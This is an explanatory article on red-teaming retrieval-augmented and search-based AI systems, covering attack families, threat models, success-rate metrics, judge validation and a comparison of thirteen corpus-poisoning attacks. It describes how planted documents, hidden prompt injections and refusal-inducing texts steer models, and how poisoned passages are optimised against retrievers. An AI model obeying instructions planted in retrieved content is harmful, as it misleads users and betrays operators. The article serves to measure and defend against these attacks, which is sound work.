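# Benchmarks and open-source tools for red-teaming generative information retrieval systems

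## Generative search and recommendation systems and how they are attacked

A generative information retrieval system is a search, question-answering or recommendation system in which a large language model (LLM) uses retrieved content to write answers or rank items. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT's web search, and a company chatbot that answers questions from the company's manuals. Red-teaming such a system means deliberately attacking it under controlled conditions to measure how it fails. An attack on an ordinary chatbot has to go through the user's message, but a retrieval system can also be attacked through the documents it retrieves. By altering a document that the model later reads, an attacker can change the answer without interacting with the model or taking part in the conversation.

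*From Matching to Generation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses "generative information retrieval" for two different things. One is generating a written answer, and the other, which researchers usually call "generative retrieval", produces no written answer. In generative retrieval, developers give every document an identifier and train a model to map queries to identifiers, so the index is stored in the model's parameters. At query time, they let the model generate only valid identifiers. Papers with "generative retrieval" in the title are often about this narrower technique, and findings about attacks on it do not necessarily apply to systems that read retrieved text and write from it.

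### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks a garden centre's assistant how to fix a lawn that is full of weeds, a question from the guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced in May. The garden centre has loaded a few thousand advice sheets, product pages and customer reviews into a searchable collection. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model as context for the answer.

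Before a question arrives, software splits the documents into short passages and builds an index over them. The retriever then compares the question with the passages and pulls out candidates. A sparse retriever adds up a weight for every word that the question and a passage share, with rare words weighing more than common ones. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them, cos(v_q, v_d) = (v_q · v_d) / (|v_q| |v_d|). It can therefore match a passage about getting rid of dandelions with a question about weeds even if they share no words. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on red-teaming RAG systems, points out that retrieval can also mean a database query, a lookup in a knowledge graph or a call to a web search engine.

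A reranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, reorders the candidates, and only the top few go to the language model. The system in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) passes on 50 documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, used a sparse retriever and passed on five paragraphs out of the 20,464,398 in their Wikipedia collection. An attacker's document can affect the output only if it is among those passed on.

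The generator is the language model that writes the answer. An and colleagues write this step as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where the model G produces the response r from an instruction i (for example, to answer only from the documents), the retrieved documents D and the question q, which a template joins into one input. For a model without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction and no documents. The operator wrote i and the customer wrote q, but D may come from almost anyone, and the model receives all three in the same stream of text.

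### Who controls the content and who writes the query

In the garden centre's assistant, the operator chooses the documents, the customer writes the query, and retrieval happens once. Other systems change one or more of these, and each change exposes the system to different attackers. The table extends a comparison of RAG, search agents and deep research agents from *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

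| System | Who controls the content | Who writes the query | Retrieval rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG over a collection | The operator, plus anyone whose text the operator loads | The user | Usually one |
| Search agent | Anyone who can publish on the web | The model, starting from the user's question | Several |
| Deep research agent | Anyone who can publish on the web, sometimes with private documents added | The model's planner and its sub-agents | Tens to hundreds |
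| LLM ranker | The sellers or site owners who wrote the items | The user | Usually one |
| LLM-based recommender | The platform, plus sellers and reviewers | Often the system itself, from the user's history | Usually one |

A search agent is a language model that issues its own web searches, often several in a row, and answers from the results. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", though the user never typed "CHS-114". Saved memories can also affect the query, so if a user once mentioned being vegan, ChatGPT may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for nearby vegan ones.

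*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) writes the agent's loop as (r_t, q_t) = π(Q, h_{t−1}). At step t, the agent π takes the original question Q and the history h of earlier steps, and produces a piece of reasoning r and the next query q. Once the agent has read an attacker's page, that page is part of h. The loop helps the attacker because the page only has to match one of the agent's queries, not the user's question, and can then steer later queries in the attacker's favor. But the attacker does not know what the agent's queries will be, and honest pages from later rounds can dilute the effect of a single planted page. A deep research agent, which writes long reports with citations, runs the same loop for much longer.

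Google's AI features are somewhere in between. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model turns the lawn question into several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and runs them concurrently. The model writes each query in the set without waiting to read the results of the previous one.

An LLM ranker reads a list of items and returns them in order of preference, for instance when a customer asks an assistant for the best weeding fork. Every text on that list comes from someone with a financial stake in the order. An LLM recommender does a similar job, but often without a typed question, building the request from what the user has bought or looked at. Luo and colleagues group ranking and recommendation systems with retrieval as "generative engines" and observe that research on manipulating them almost always tests a single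 round of ranking.

### Where the attacks enter

Surveys divide the pipeline differently. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists three attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can act: the corpus, the retriever and the generator. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list four in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) lists eight. The families of attack vary less between surveys than these divisions do, and the garden centre example can illustrate all of them.

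Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents in a collection so that the system retrieves them and answers wrongly. For example, an attacker might add an advice sheet claiming that January is the best month to reseed a lawn, which the assistant then repeats. For this to work, the retriever must pick the sheet for the target question, and the generator must base its answer on it. A page that keeps repeating the words of the question may rank well but still not affect the answer. On the open web, an attacker can also edit a page that agents already read, such as a forum thread, and benefit from its existing ranking.

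In indirect prompt injection, the retrieved content hides instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. A gardening blog with no false claims might contain a request, in white text on a white background, that any AI reading the page end its answer with a rhyme. The January sheet, by contrast, contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them in retrieved text would miss it. Luo and colleagues emphasize this point because a research agent's job is to draw conclusions from what it reads.

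Ranking manipulation aims to change the order or prominence of results. For example, a seller might rewrite the description of its weeding fork until the LLM ranker puts it first. The common commercial form is generative engine optimization (GEO), in which owners edit their own content so that an LLM-based system shows, cites or ranks it more prominently. Luo and colleagues see a continuum from legitimate optimization to malicious manipulation. Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, which the company made explicit on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). They forbid hidden text and cloaking, where a site shows search engines a different page from the one people see. But the policies depend largely on intent and on how a site serves its pages, and neither is visible in a product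 description given to a ranker, so anyone building a test of ranking manipulation has to decide separately what counts as cheating.

Refusal-inducing documents stop the system from answering. For example, an advice sheet in the collection states that all lawn advice is under review, so the assistant tells the customer that it cannot help. Security researchers call this denial of service. The document enters the collection the same way a poisoned one does, but it damages the system's availability, whereas the January sheet damages the integrity of the answer.

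In a harmful request, the attacker is the user, who enters a query asking for something the operator's policy forbids. An and colleagues include unauthorized practice of law among their risk categories, so a mild example would be a customer who asks the garden assistant for a legal opinion against the neighbour whose weeds keep spreading. It is debatable whether harmful requests belong with attacks on retrieval. Xu and colleagues exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) that work through the prompt alone, but include any threat that external knowledge materially amplifies. By that rule, harmful requests count whenever the retrieved documents make the model more likely to comply.

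Data extraction attacks also use the query. If the garden centre has also loaded its supplier contracts, a customer might ask a series of innocent-sounding questions until the answers reveal the wholesale price of grass seed. In a weaker version, membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether a particular document is in the collection.

These families overlap because their names describe different aspects of an attack. "Corpus poisoning" describes how the attack enters the system, "prompt injection" the kind of text it uses, and "refusal-inducing" its effect. A planted document with a hidden instruction to refuse belongs to all three. Xu and colleagues classify each attack by the first point in the pipeline where it acts. This leaves only one of their 64 attack papers under exploitation of retrieved context, partly because papers that plant documents containing instructions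 count as poisoning. Statistics about which attacks are common depend heavily on how the attacks are classified.

### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker's knowledge is usually classified as white-box or black-box access. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a model's architecture, parameters or even training data, and black-box access as interaction only through the public interface.

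An attacker may have different access to each part of a pipeline. For example, they may have the retriever's weights, because the operator downloaded an open model, but know nothing about the generator. With a dense retriever's weights, the attacker can calculate how each change of wording moves a passage's vector towards the question's vector, and so search efficiently for a text that ranks highly. Without the weights, the attacker can try different texts and observe the output, or prepare a text on a similar open model and hope that it transfers. Someone who publishes a web page for a search agent to find may have even less information, since Luo and colleagues note that such attackers usually know neither the user's queries nor the model and its prompts. A successful white-box attack therefore shows what an attacker with unusually good access could do.

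An attacker's capability, meaning what they can change, is separate from their knowledge. Some attackers can only publish a new page, while others can edit someone else's page or insert an entry directly into the search results. Luo and colleagues arrange these and several other capabilities in levels from C0 to C6. They argue that an evaluation should report both knowledge and capability, since success rates are not comparable otherwise. This seems right as a minimum requirement.

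### What a test of the bare model misses

Most of these attacks can't be tested on a model alone, because it has no document collection to poison, no search rankings to manipulate and no supplier contracts to leak. Harmful requests seem to be the exception, because a tester can ask the model the forbidden question directly and see whether it refuses.

An and colleagues found that a model that refuses a harmful question on its own may answer it when given retrieved documents, even if the documents are safe. Sometimes the model uses harmless material for a harmful purpose, as when it turned a document explaining climate change denial and how to counter it into a speech promoting denial. Sometimes it adds unsafe content from its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that refusals fail to carry over because safety training does not match the task of synthesizing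 source documents, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

Testing the model alone can overstate a danger as well as miss one. In a RAG system, the attacker's prompt is also the search query, so a prompt tuned against the bare model, or against one set of documents, may retrieve different documents and stop working. Fixing the model also does not secure the whole system. Xu and colleagues point out that alignment and injection detection can help once the content has reached the generator, but that neither by itself prevents corpus poisoning, retrieval manipulation or the extraction of private knowledge.

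### Red-teaming, benchmarks, frameworks and toolkits

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". But in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared published exercises and found no agreement on their purpose, what access testers get or what testers report. They warn that treating red-teaming as a catch-all answer to safety worries verges on security theatre.

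Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after a test. These include what is being evaluated and with which safeguards, what the threat model is, what counts as success, and whether someone else could reproduce the test. The first question is harder to answer for retrieval systems than for bare models, because changing the retriever or the collection creates a different system for testing purposes, even if the language model stays the same.

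Red-teaming as measurement is also narrower than what many companies call red-teaming. Experts who try things until something breaks may well find a serious flaw, but they cannot say how often it would occur. Estimating that frequency requires known cases and a rule for scoring them, which three kinds of software supply to different degrees.

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule. According to Luo and colleagues, SafeSearch has 300 test cases, each with one unreliable website placed among real search results, and uses a checklist to decide whether the attack succeeded. A framework is code that generates and runs such cases. *MIRROR*, which searches for new attacks on RAG agents, is closer to a framework. A toolkit is general software for attacking any system the tester chooses. One example is Promptfoo, an open-source program in which the tester connects a target, selects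 the attacks and sets the conditions for passing.

The difference affects whether reported scores can be compared. Two teams that run the same benchmark have at least faced the same cases, but a framework may produce new cases on every run, and a toolkit's pass rate describes one target under the attacks that one tester selected. Authors use the labels loosely, so a release's name is a poor guide to which of these it contains. Luo and colleagues, for example, put "benchmark or evaluation framework" into a single category when they sort the literature.

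## How a red-team test is built and scored

A test case for a generative information retrieval system has roughly the same parts whether it comes from a benchmark or a toolkit. For the garden centre's assistant, a tester might pick the query "When should I reseed my lawn?" and plant the false advice sheet that recommends January. The system under test is the assistant with its collection, retriever, prompt and model. The tester also needs an exact statement of the attacker's goal (here, an answer that recommends January) and a judge to decide whether the answer meets it. The judge can be a person, a simple program or a language model. In a clean control run, the assistant answers the same query without the planted sheet.

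The choice of queries limits what a test can show. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) used only questions with one short factual answer. They had GPT-4 generate a wrong answer to each of 100 such questions and checked by hand that it differed from the true one. Successful attacks are easy to recognise with these questions, but the results are a poor guide to how a system handles open-ended requests, such as planning a garden.

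A test case that no system ever fails would make every system look safe. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) filtered out such cases in *SAFESEARCH* by running each candidate case on a baseline search agent, with and without an unreliable page in the search results. They kept a case only if the harmful outcome appeared with the page and not without it. Because every page in the test has already misled one agent, the scores probably overstate how often an arbitrary unreliable page would mislead an agent.

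### From retrieval to the attacker's goal

Most benchmarks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal the benchmark defines. Zou and colleagues count a planted text as successful if the system retrieves it (the retrieval condition) and the model then gives the target answer (the generation condition).

Retrieval success at k is the share of queries for which at least one planted text is among the top k passages, which are the ones the model receives. It can depend heavily on k. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted an unrelated sentence at the start of relevant passages and added the altered copies to the candidates to be ranked. MiniLM, a small reranker, put the altered copy first in only 0.4% of trials, but in the top five in 62.5%.

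When a tester plants several texts per query, precision is the share of the k retrieved passages that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted texts that the system retrieves. Zou and colleagues combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three differ from retrieval success. For example, average recall can be 50% when the system finds half the planted texts for every query, which makes retrieval success 100%, or when it finds all of them for half the queries and none for the rest, which makes retrieval success 50%.

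If the target answer appears only when the system has retrieved the planted text, the two conditions multiply:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(goal reached | retrieved)

Suppose a tester runs 200 queries. The system retrieves the planted text for 120 of them and gives the target answer for 84 of those 120. In the clean runs, it gives the target answer for 8 of the 200.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
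|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success at k | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Conditional success | 84 / 120 | 70% |
| End-to-end ASR | 0.60 × 0.70 = 84 / 200 | 42% |
| Target answer in clean runs | 8 / 200 | 4% |
| Net effect | 42% − 4% | 38 points |

For the same attack and model, a test that skips retrieval and pastes the planted text straight into the prompt would give about 70%, while a test of the whole pipeline would give 42%. The two factors also help locate a weakness, since a better retriever should lower the 60% and a model less easily influenced by planted text should lower the 70%.

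The clean runs matter because a system can give the target answer without an attack. In one comparison by Zou and colleagues, the measured ASR was 2% even though the system never retrieved the planted texts. Those two percentage points would matter for an attack with an ASR of 5%, though hardly for one with an ASR of 90%.

Accuracy without attack is the share of queries that the system answers correctly from the clean collection. In the default setup of Zou and colleagues, it was 70%, 80% or 83%, depending on the dataset. When a system gets 30% of the questions wrong without an attack, some of the attacker's successes only replace one wrong answer with another. Testers also need this figure to compare defences, because an assistant that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless. For open-ended queries, Dong and colleagues instead use a helpfulness score from 0 to 100, which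 measures how useful an answer appears, not whether it is correct.

An ASR also depends on how many attempts each case allows. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose 392 because a published comparison of two jailbreaks had scored one method at 89% on the best of 392 responses per request and the other at 31% on a single response. In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent each harmful request 50 times with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes responses more random, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Either way of counting can be valid. Counting the best of many attempts suits a user who can keep retrying, while counting a single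 attempt suits someone who plants a page and may get only one chance with each reader.

### Outcome, process and cost

ASR, net effect and accuracy are outcome metrics because they describe what the user ends up with. Retrieval success is a process metric because it records how far the attack got. For agents that write reports, testers can also record whether the agent opened the planted page and whether the report cited it. Luo and colleagues describe WARP, an attack that edits a popular web page. Agents retrieved the edited page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. But an agent may cite a page only to disagree with it, so testers also need to check the report's conclusions.

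Resource metrics usually measure the attacker's effort. Zou and colleagues count the language model queries needed to write each planted text, which averaged fewer than three, and the computing time needed to help the retriever find it. The second step took about 26 seconds per text with access to the retriever's weights and almost no time without it, because the method then just puts the question in front of the text. Luo and colleagues also list availability and cost to the system's operator among the security goals for research agents, since planted content might send an agent into an endless loop or run up large bills. A test of an attack meant to run up bills uses the size of the bill as its outcome measure.

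### Ranks and detection rates

In ranking manipulation, there is often no target answer, only an item that should move up. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, a benchmark for LLM rankers, measure the movement by normalized rank gain:

NRG = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

Here r is the item's rank, where 1 is best, and L is the length of the list. An item that moves from 7th to 3rd of 10 gains 4/9, or 0.44, and one that moves from last to first gains 1. Moving from 5th to 1st also gives 0.44, though it is presumably worth much more to a seller. Nimase and colleagues therefore also report how often an edit moves an item into first place. Counting all items in first place would overstate every method's success, since 9% of their items rank first without any edit.

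LLM rankers tend to favour certain positions in the input list, so input order can affect the result. Nimase and colleagues therefore shuffle each list into ten random orders and take the median rank of the item being tested. They use the same ten orders for the original and edited descriptions, so that an effect of the shuffling is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

Some benchmarks also measure how easily a filter could catch the manipulation. A filter gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold t. Its false-positive rate is the share of unaltered texts it flags, and its hit rate is the share of manipulated ones. Lowering t raises both, so a hit rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. The tester can fix an acceptable false-positive rate f, choose the t that produces it on unaltered texts, and then report

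hit rate at f = P(score > t | manipulated)

Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random manipulated text scores higher than a random unaltered one, with 0.5 being chance. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed filter uses only one. In GEO-BENCH, an LLM-based filter reached an AUROC of 0.91 against one style of rewriting, but caught only 31% of the rewrites when the false-positive rate was fixed at 6%. Even at that rate, the filter would flag 600 honest product descriptions in a shop with 10,000 of them.

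A threshold also may not carry over from one collection to another. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier to recognise injected text, using hateful sentences as examples. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the passages in a general web collection but 12.6% in a collection of financial questions and answers. They suspect that coarse language in user-written posts caused the false positives.

### How precise a success rate is

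An ASR is an estimate from a sample of cases. If the true rate is p and the n cases are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 50%, the margin is ±13 points with 60 cases and ±6 points with 300. SafeSearch has only 60 cases for each of its five types of risk, so its scores for each type are much less certain than its overall scores. The 42% in the worked example has a margin of about ±7 points.

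The margin of error is wider for the difference between two systems' scores. If each system scores about 50% on a separate set of 60 cases, the margin is ±18 percentage points. Running both systems on the same cases usually narrows it, because the tester can compare results case by case. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds in all 60 cases, the calculated margin is zero, even though an attack with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in all 60 about one time in twenty.

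All of this assumes that the cases are independent, which they often are not. Suppose a tester gets 300 cases by writing five planted texts for each of 60 queries. If the system knows one of the topics well, all five texts for that query may fail together. With m cases per query and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0, the effective sample size is the full 300 cases. At ρ = 0.5 it falls to 100, with a margin of error of ±10 points, and at ρ = 1 it falls to 60. Repeated runs of one query likewise count for less than the same number of independent cases.

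GEO-BENCH uses each item in a list as a target in turn, which gives 729 targets from 83 lists. Targets from the same list share a query, a set of competitors and an original ranking, so Nimase and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole lists. They draw lists at random with replacement within each dataset, recompute the average, and repeat this 5,000 times to see how much the average varies.

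### Checking the judge against people

A margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, but not for mistakes in deciding which cases succeeded. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the system's response. This check takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it would wrongly count "January is the wrong month to reseed" as a success for the January sheet. When they checked the responses by hand, the automatic ASR was higher than the manual ASR in eight of ten comparisons, by up to eight points.

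Most benchmarks score open-ended answers with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output counts as a success. To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of outputs, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the two sets of labels. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports such a check on 500 responses. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 454 of them (91%). But in 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge had labeled a safe response unsafe, typically a clear refusal followed by harmless information on the same topic. As a result, the judge labeled 45% of the responses unsafe, compared with 37% for the human labelers.

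Judges can also miss harmful responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a check of 270 responses in which the judge missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 10 harmless ones, so its ASRs were too low. The paper gives the miss rate as 9.6% of all 270 responses, but the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The two experts who labelled the sample also disagreed on some responses. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

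Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect a reported score. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system's outputs, and 90% and 30% on the second's. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. A single agreement figure, such as the more than 95% that Dong and colleagues report for their checklist judge, does not show how the errors split between false positives and false negatives.

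If the judge has the same error rates in both runs, subtracting the result of a clean control run removes the fixed amount that false alarms add to the score. But the difference is still (TPR − FPR) times the true net effect. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the 38 points in the worked example would correspond to a true effect of about 44.

An attack can change a judge's error rates by changing the style of the outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is based on 6,642 outputs from jailbreak tests that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than guessing. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of judges can't replace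 human labels.

The title claims more than this evidence supports. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample as harmful, which makes the sample unusually hard, and human labellers never saw the outputs that the judge had marked safe. The study therefore shows that false alarms can badly inflate an ASR, but not how often judges miss real successes. It also tested models without retrieval, so its error rates may not apply to answers written from documents.

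### When planted text deceives the judge

In a retrieval test, the judge may have to read the attacker's text. Tamber and Lin tested this with relevance judges, which are language models that score how well a passage answers a query. Scores run from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. The judges were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, both from 2024.

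Stuffing a random passage with the query's words, an old trick against search engines, hardly worked. GPT-4o gave such passages a 3 in at most 0.2% of cases. Inserting a random sentence at the start of a relevant passage worked much better, with GPT-4o still giving a 3 in 53% of cases and Llama in 23%. Adding a second unrelated sentence raised GPT-4o's figure to 56%. When the inserted sentences were hateful, GPT-4o still gave a 3 in 41% of cases, compared with 63% for harmless sentences of similar length.

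Tamber and Lin also report that GPT-4o gave at least a 2 to 98% of the passages with one inserted sentence. Their scale defines a 2 as a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes a good passage with a stray sentence in it. The 98% figure is therefore less alarming than it looks, though the 3s it includes are clearer mistakes.

Telling GPT-4o not to give a 3 to any passage with unrelated content cut the share of 3s on one set of queries from 42.5% to 9.8% across all the random-sentence attacks. But it also increased the judge's average distance from human relevance scores from 0.56 to 0.64 points on the four-point scale. A tester who hardens a judge against planted text therefore has to validate it again on ordinary passages.

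## Benchmarks that poison a document collection

Most benchmarks of corpus poisoning take a public question-answering dataset and plant a few texts among its several million passages. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation depends on whether the attacker knows the question in advance and on how many correct passages compete with the planted ones.

### Early attacks

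Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked only the retriever. They wanted a passage that a dense retriever would return for many questions at once, including questions the attacker had never seen. If E_q and E_p are the functions that turn a question and a passage into vectors, they looked for the passage a with the highest average similarity to a set Q of training questions:

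(1/|Q|) × Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

The attack starts from a random passage and replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time over 5,000 steps, using the retriever's weights to estimate which replacement would help most. To produce several passages, it groups similar training questions and optimises one passage for each group.

"Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages" counts an attack as successful if a planted passage appears in the top 20 results. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples, a single planted passage in a collection of 2.6 million succeeded for 84% of the test questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real Google searches. The other four retrievers in the main experiment were harder to attack, with success rates between 19% and 81% for 50 passages. The 50 passages optimised against Contriever on NQ also succeeded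 for 94% of questions in a collection of financial documents.

But the attacker needs the weights of the retriever that the target system uses. Passages made for one model worked on a similar model less than 0.5% of the time and never on a model from a different family, and they had no effect on BM25, a standard sparse retriever. The optimised text was also unnatural enough for simple filters to catch. These early experiments tested only whether the passages were retrieved, not whether a language model would use them in its answers.

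Zou and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumptions for PoisonedRAG. Their attacker knows the exact question but, in the black-box version, has no access to the retriever or the language model. Each planted text is the question plus a model-written passage that supports the wrong answer. Planting five such texts per question among 2,681,468 clean texts from NQ gave an ASR of 97%, compared with less than 70% for each of five rival methods. This is also an early result, and it is hard to repeat exactly because the experiments used PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available.

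### Thirteen attacks under the same rules

Later papers proposed more attacks, but each tested its own on a different set of questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB), uses five question-answering datasets: NQ, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ.

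For each dataset, they drew 500 questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini invent a wrong answer to each, which served as the attack's target answer. For attacks that aim at a refusal, the target answer was "I don't know" instead. They then put the questions to the clean system, discarded those for which it already gave the target answer, and sampled 100 of the rest. They selected questions separately for each type of attack, so small differences in results between types may come from the questions.

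The default system retrieved passages with Contriever, passed the top five to GPT-4o-mini and asked for a short answer. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the output matched the target. Using this fairly weak model kept the cost down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one attack on NQ cost about $10, compared with $390 with GPT-4.

Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a particular wrong answer, and three to make it refuse to answer a particular question. The attacker knows the question in all ten. The other three are meant to make the system refuse any question that contains a trigger, such as a company's name, so the attacker needs to know only the trigger. The table shows the ASR on NQ and on two versions of it expanded with extra correct texts.

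| Attack | Goal | Access to retriever | ASR on NQ | With 5 extra texts per question | With 30 extra texts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Wrong answer | None | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Wrong answer | Weights | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| AGGD | Wrong answer | Weights | 51% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | Wrong answer | None | 94% | 16% | 8% |
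| Prompt injection, white-box | Wrong answer | Weights | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Wrong answer | None | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Wrong answer | None | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | Refusal | None | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| JamOracle | Refusal | None | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| JamOpt | Refusal | None | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on trigger | Weights | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | Refusal on trigger | Weights | 35% | 1% | 1% |
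| Phantom | Refusal on trigger | Weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simple attacks did at least as well as elaborate ones on the original datasets. Black-box prompt injection, which copies the question and adds an instruction to give the target answer, succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases across the five datasets. Black-box PoisonedRAG, which requires generating a convincing false passage, succeeded in 62% to 91%. Among attacks that aim to cause refusals, JamInject, which plants an instruction to refuse, did much better on NQ than JamOpt, which refines its text by trial and error against the system.

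Using the retriever's weights did not help much either. With 100 questions, the gap between 62% and 64% is well within the margin of error. Copying the question into the planted text is already enough to get that text retrieved, so a more sophisticated search can improve little.

Black-box PoisonedRAG's ASR of 62% is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, even though the retriever found nearly all the planted texts. The shortfall seems to come from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the texts and often failed to produce a passage that supported the wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them instead, the ASR rose to 84%. BadRAG and Phantom also fell well short of their published results.

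### When correct passages compete

To build the expanded datasets, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write extra texts supporting the correct answer to each targeted question, five for the medium version and thirty for the large one. As in PoisonedRAG, they put the question in front of each text.

On the original datasets, the model often read almost nothing but planted text. RSB plants five texts per question and gives the model five retrieved passages, so the F1 score for retrieval equals the share of those passages that are planted. For black-box PoisonedRAG, this share was 96% on NQ and 100% on HotpotQA. A model that answered wrongly under these conditions had little or no true evidence to weigh against the planted text.

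PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved texts on NQ fell to 48% with five extra texts per question and to 19% with thirty. At 48%, the attack changed only 11% of the answers, so it failed mostly at the generation stage. Black-box prompt injection lost more at retrieval, where its share fell from 91% to 20%, and its ASR was 16%.

CorruptRAG-AK held up best. Its texts mention both the correct answer and the target answer, and a language model rewrites them to read like ordinary information. With five extra texts per question, it filled only 40% of the places on NQ, fewer than PoisonedRAG, but reached an ASR of 50%. With thirty, its ASR was still 12% to 44%, depending on the dataset. The paper's introduction credits the simpler CorruptRAG-AS instead, but the results don't support this, because that version's ASR fell to 3% or less on every large expansion.

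Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a collection can passively make it more robust. I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, because the added content answers exactly the questions under attack. The medium version of NQ adds only 500 texts to 2.7 million, all for targeted questions. An operator who does not know the targets would have to add such texts for every question worth attacking. The results do suggest that a question is harder to attack when the collection has many good passages on it than when a single document answers it.

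### Other system designs

RSB also includes six RAG systems that are more complex than basic RAG. Zhang and colleagues reused the texts written for basic RAG, so the attacker had not adapted to the new designs. The table gives the ASR on the original NQ for three of the attacks.

| System | Difference from basic RAG | Prompt injection, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | JamOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
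| Basic RAG | None | 94% | 88% | 87% |
| AAR (sequential) | Uses a retriever adapted to work with many language models | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| SuRe (branching) | Drafts several answers and compares summaries of their evidence | 67% | 63% | 21% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | Uses a classifier to decide whether to retrieve | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| IRCoT (loop) | Keeps retrieving until the response contains an answer | 94% | 87% | 87% |
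| RQRAG (loop) | Splits the question into sub-questions | 71% | 73% | 11% |
| FLARE (loop) | Retrieves only if the model is unsure of its own answer | 4% | 12% | 5% |

FLARE looks by far the safest, but mainly because it often answers without retrieving anything from the collection. This works for NQ, whose questions concern public facts that a language model may have memorised, though it still lowers accuracy. In runs on the medium expansion where no planted text was retrieved, basic RAG answered every question correctly and FLARE answered 83% correctly. Skipping retrieval would presumably reduce accuracy much more for a company chatbot whose answers exist only in internal manuals.

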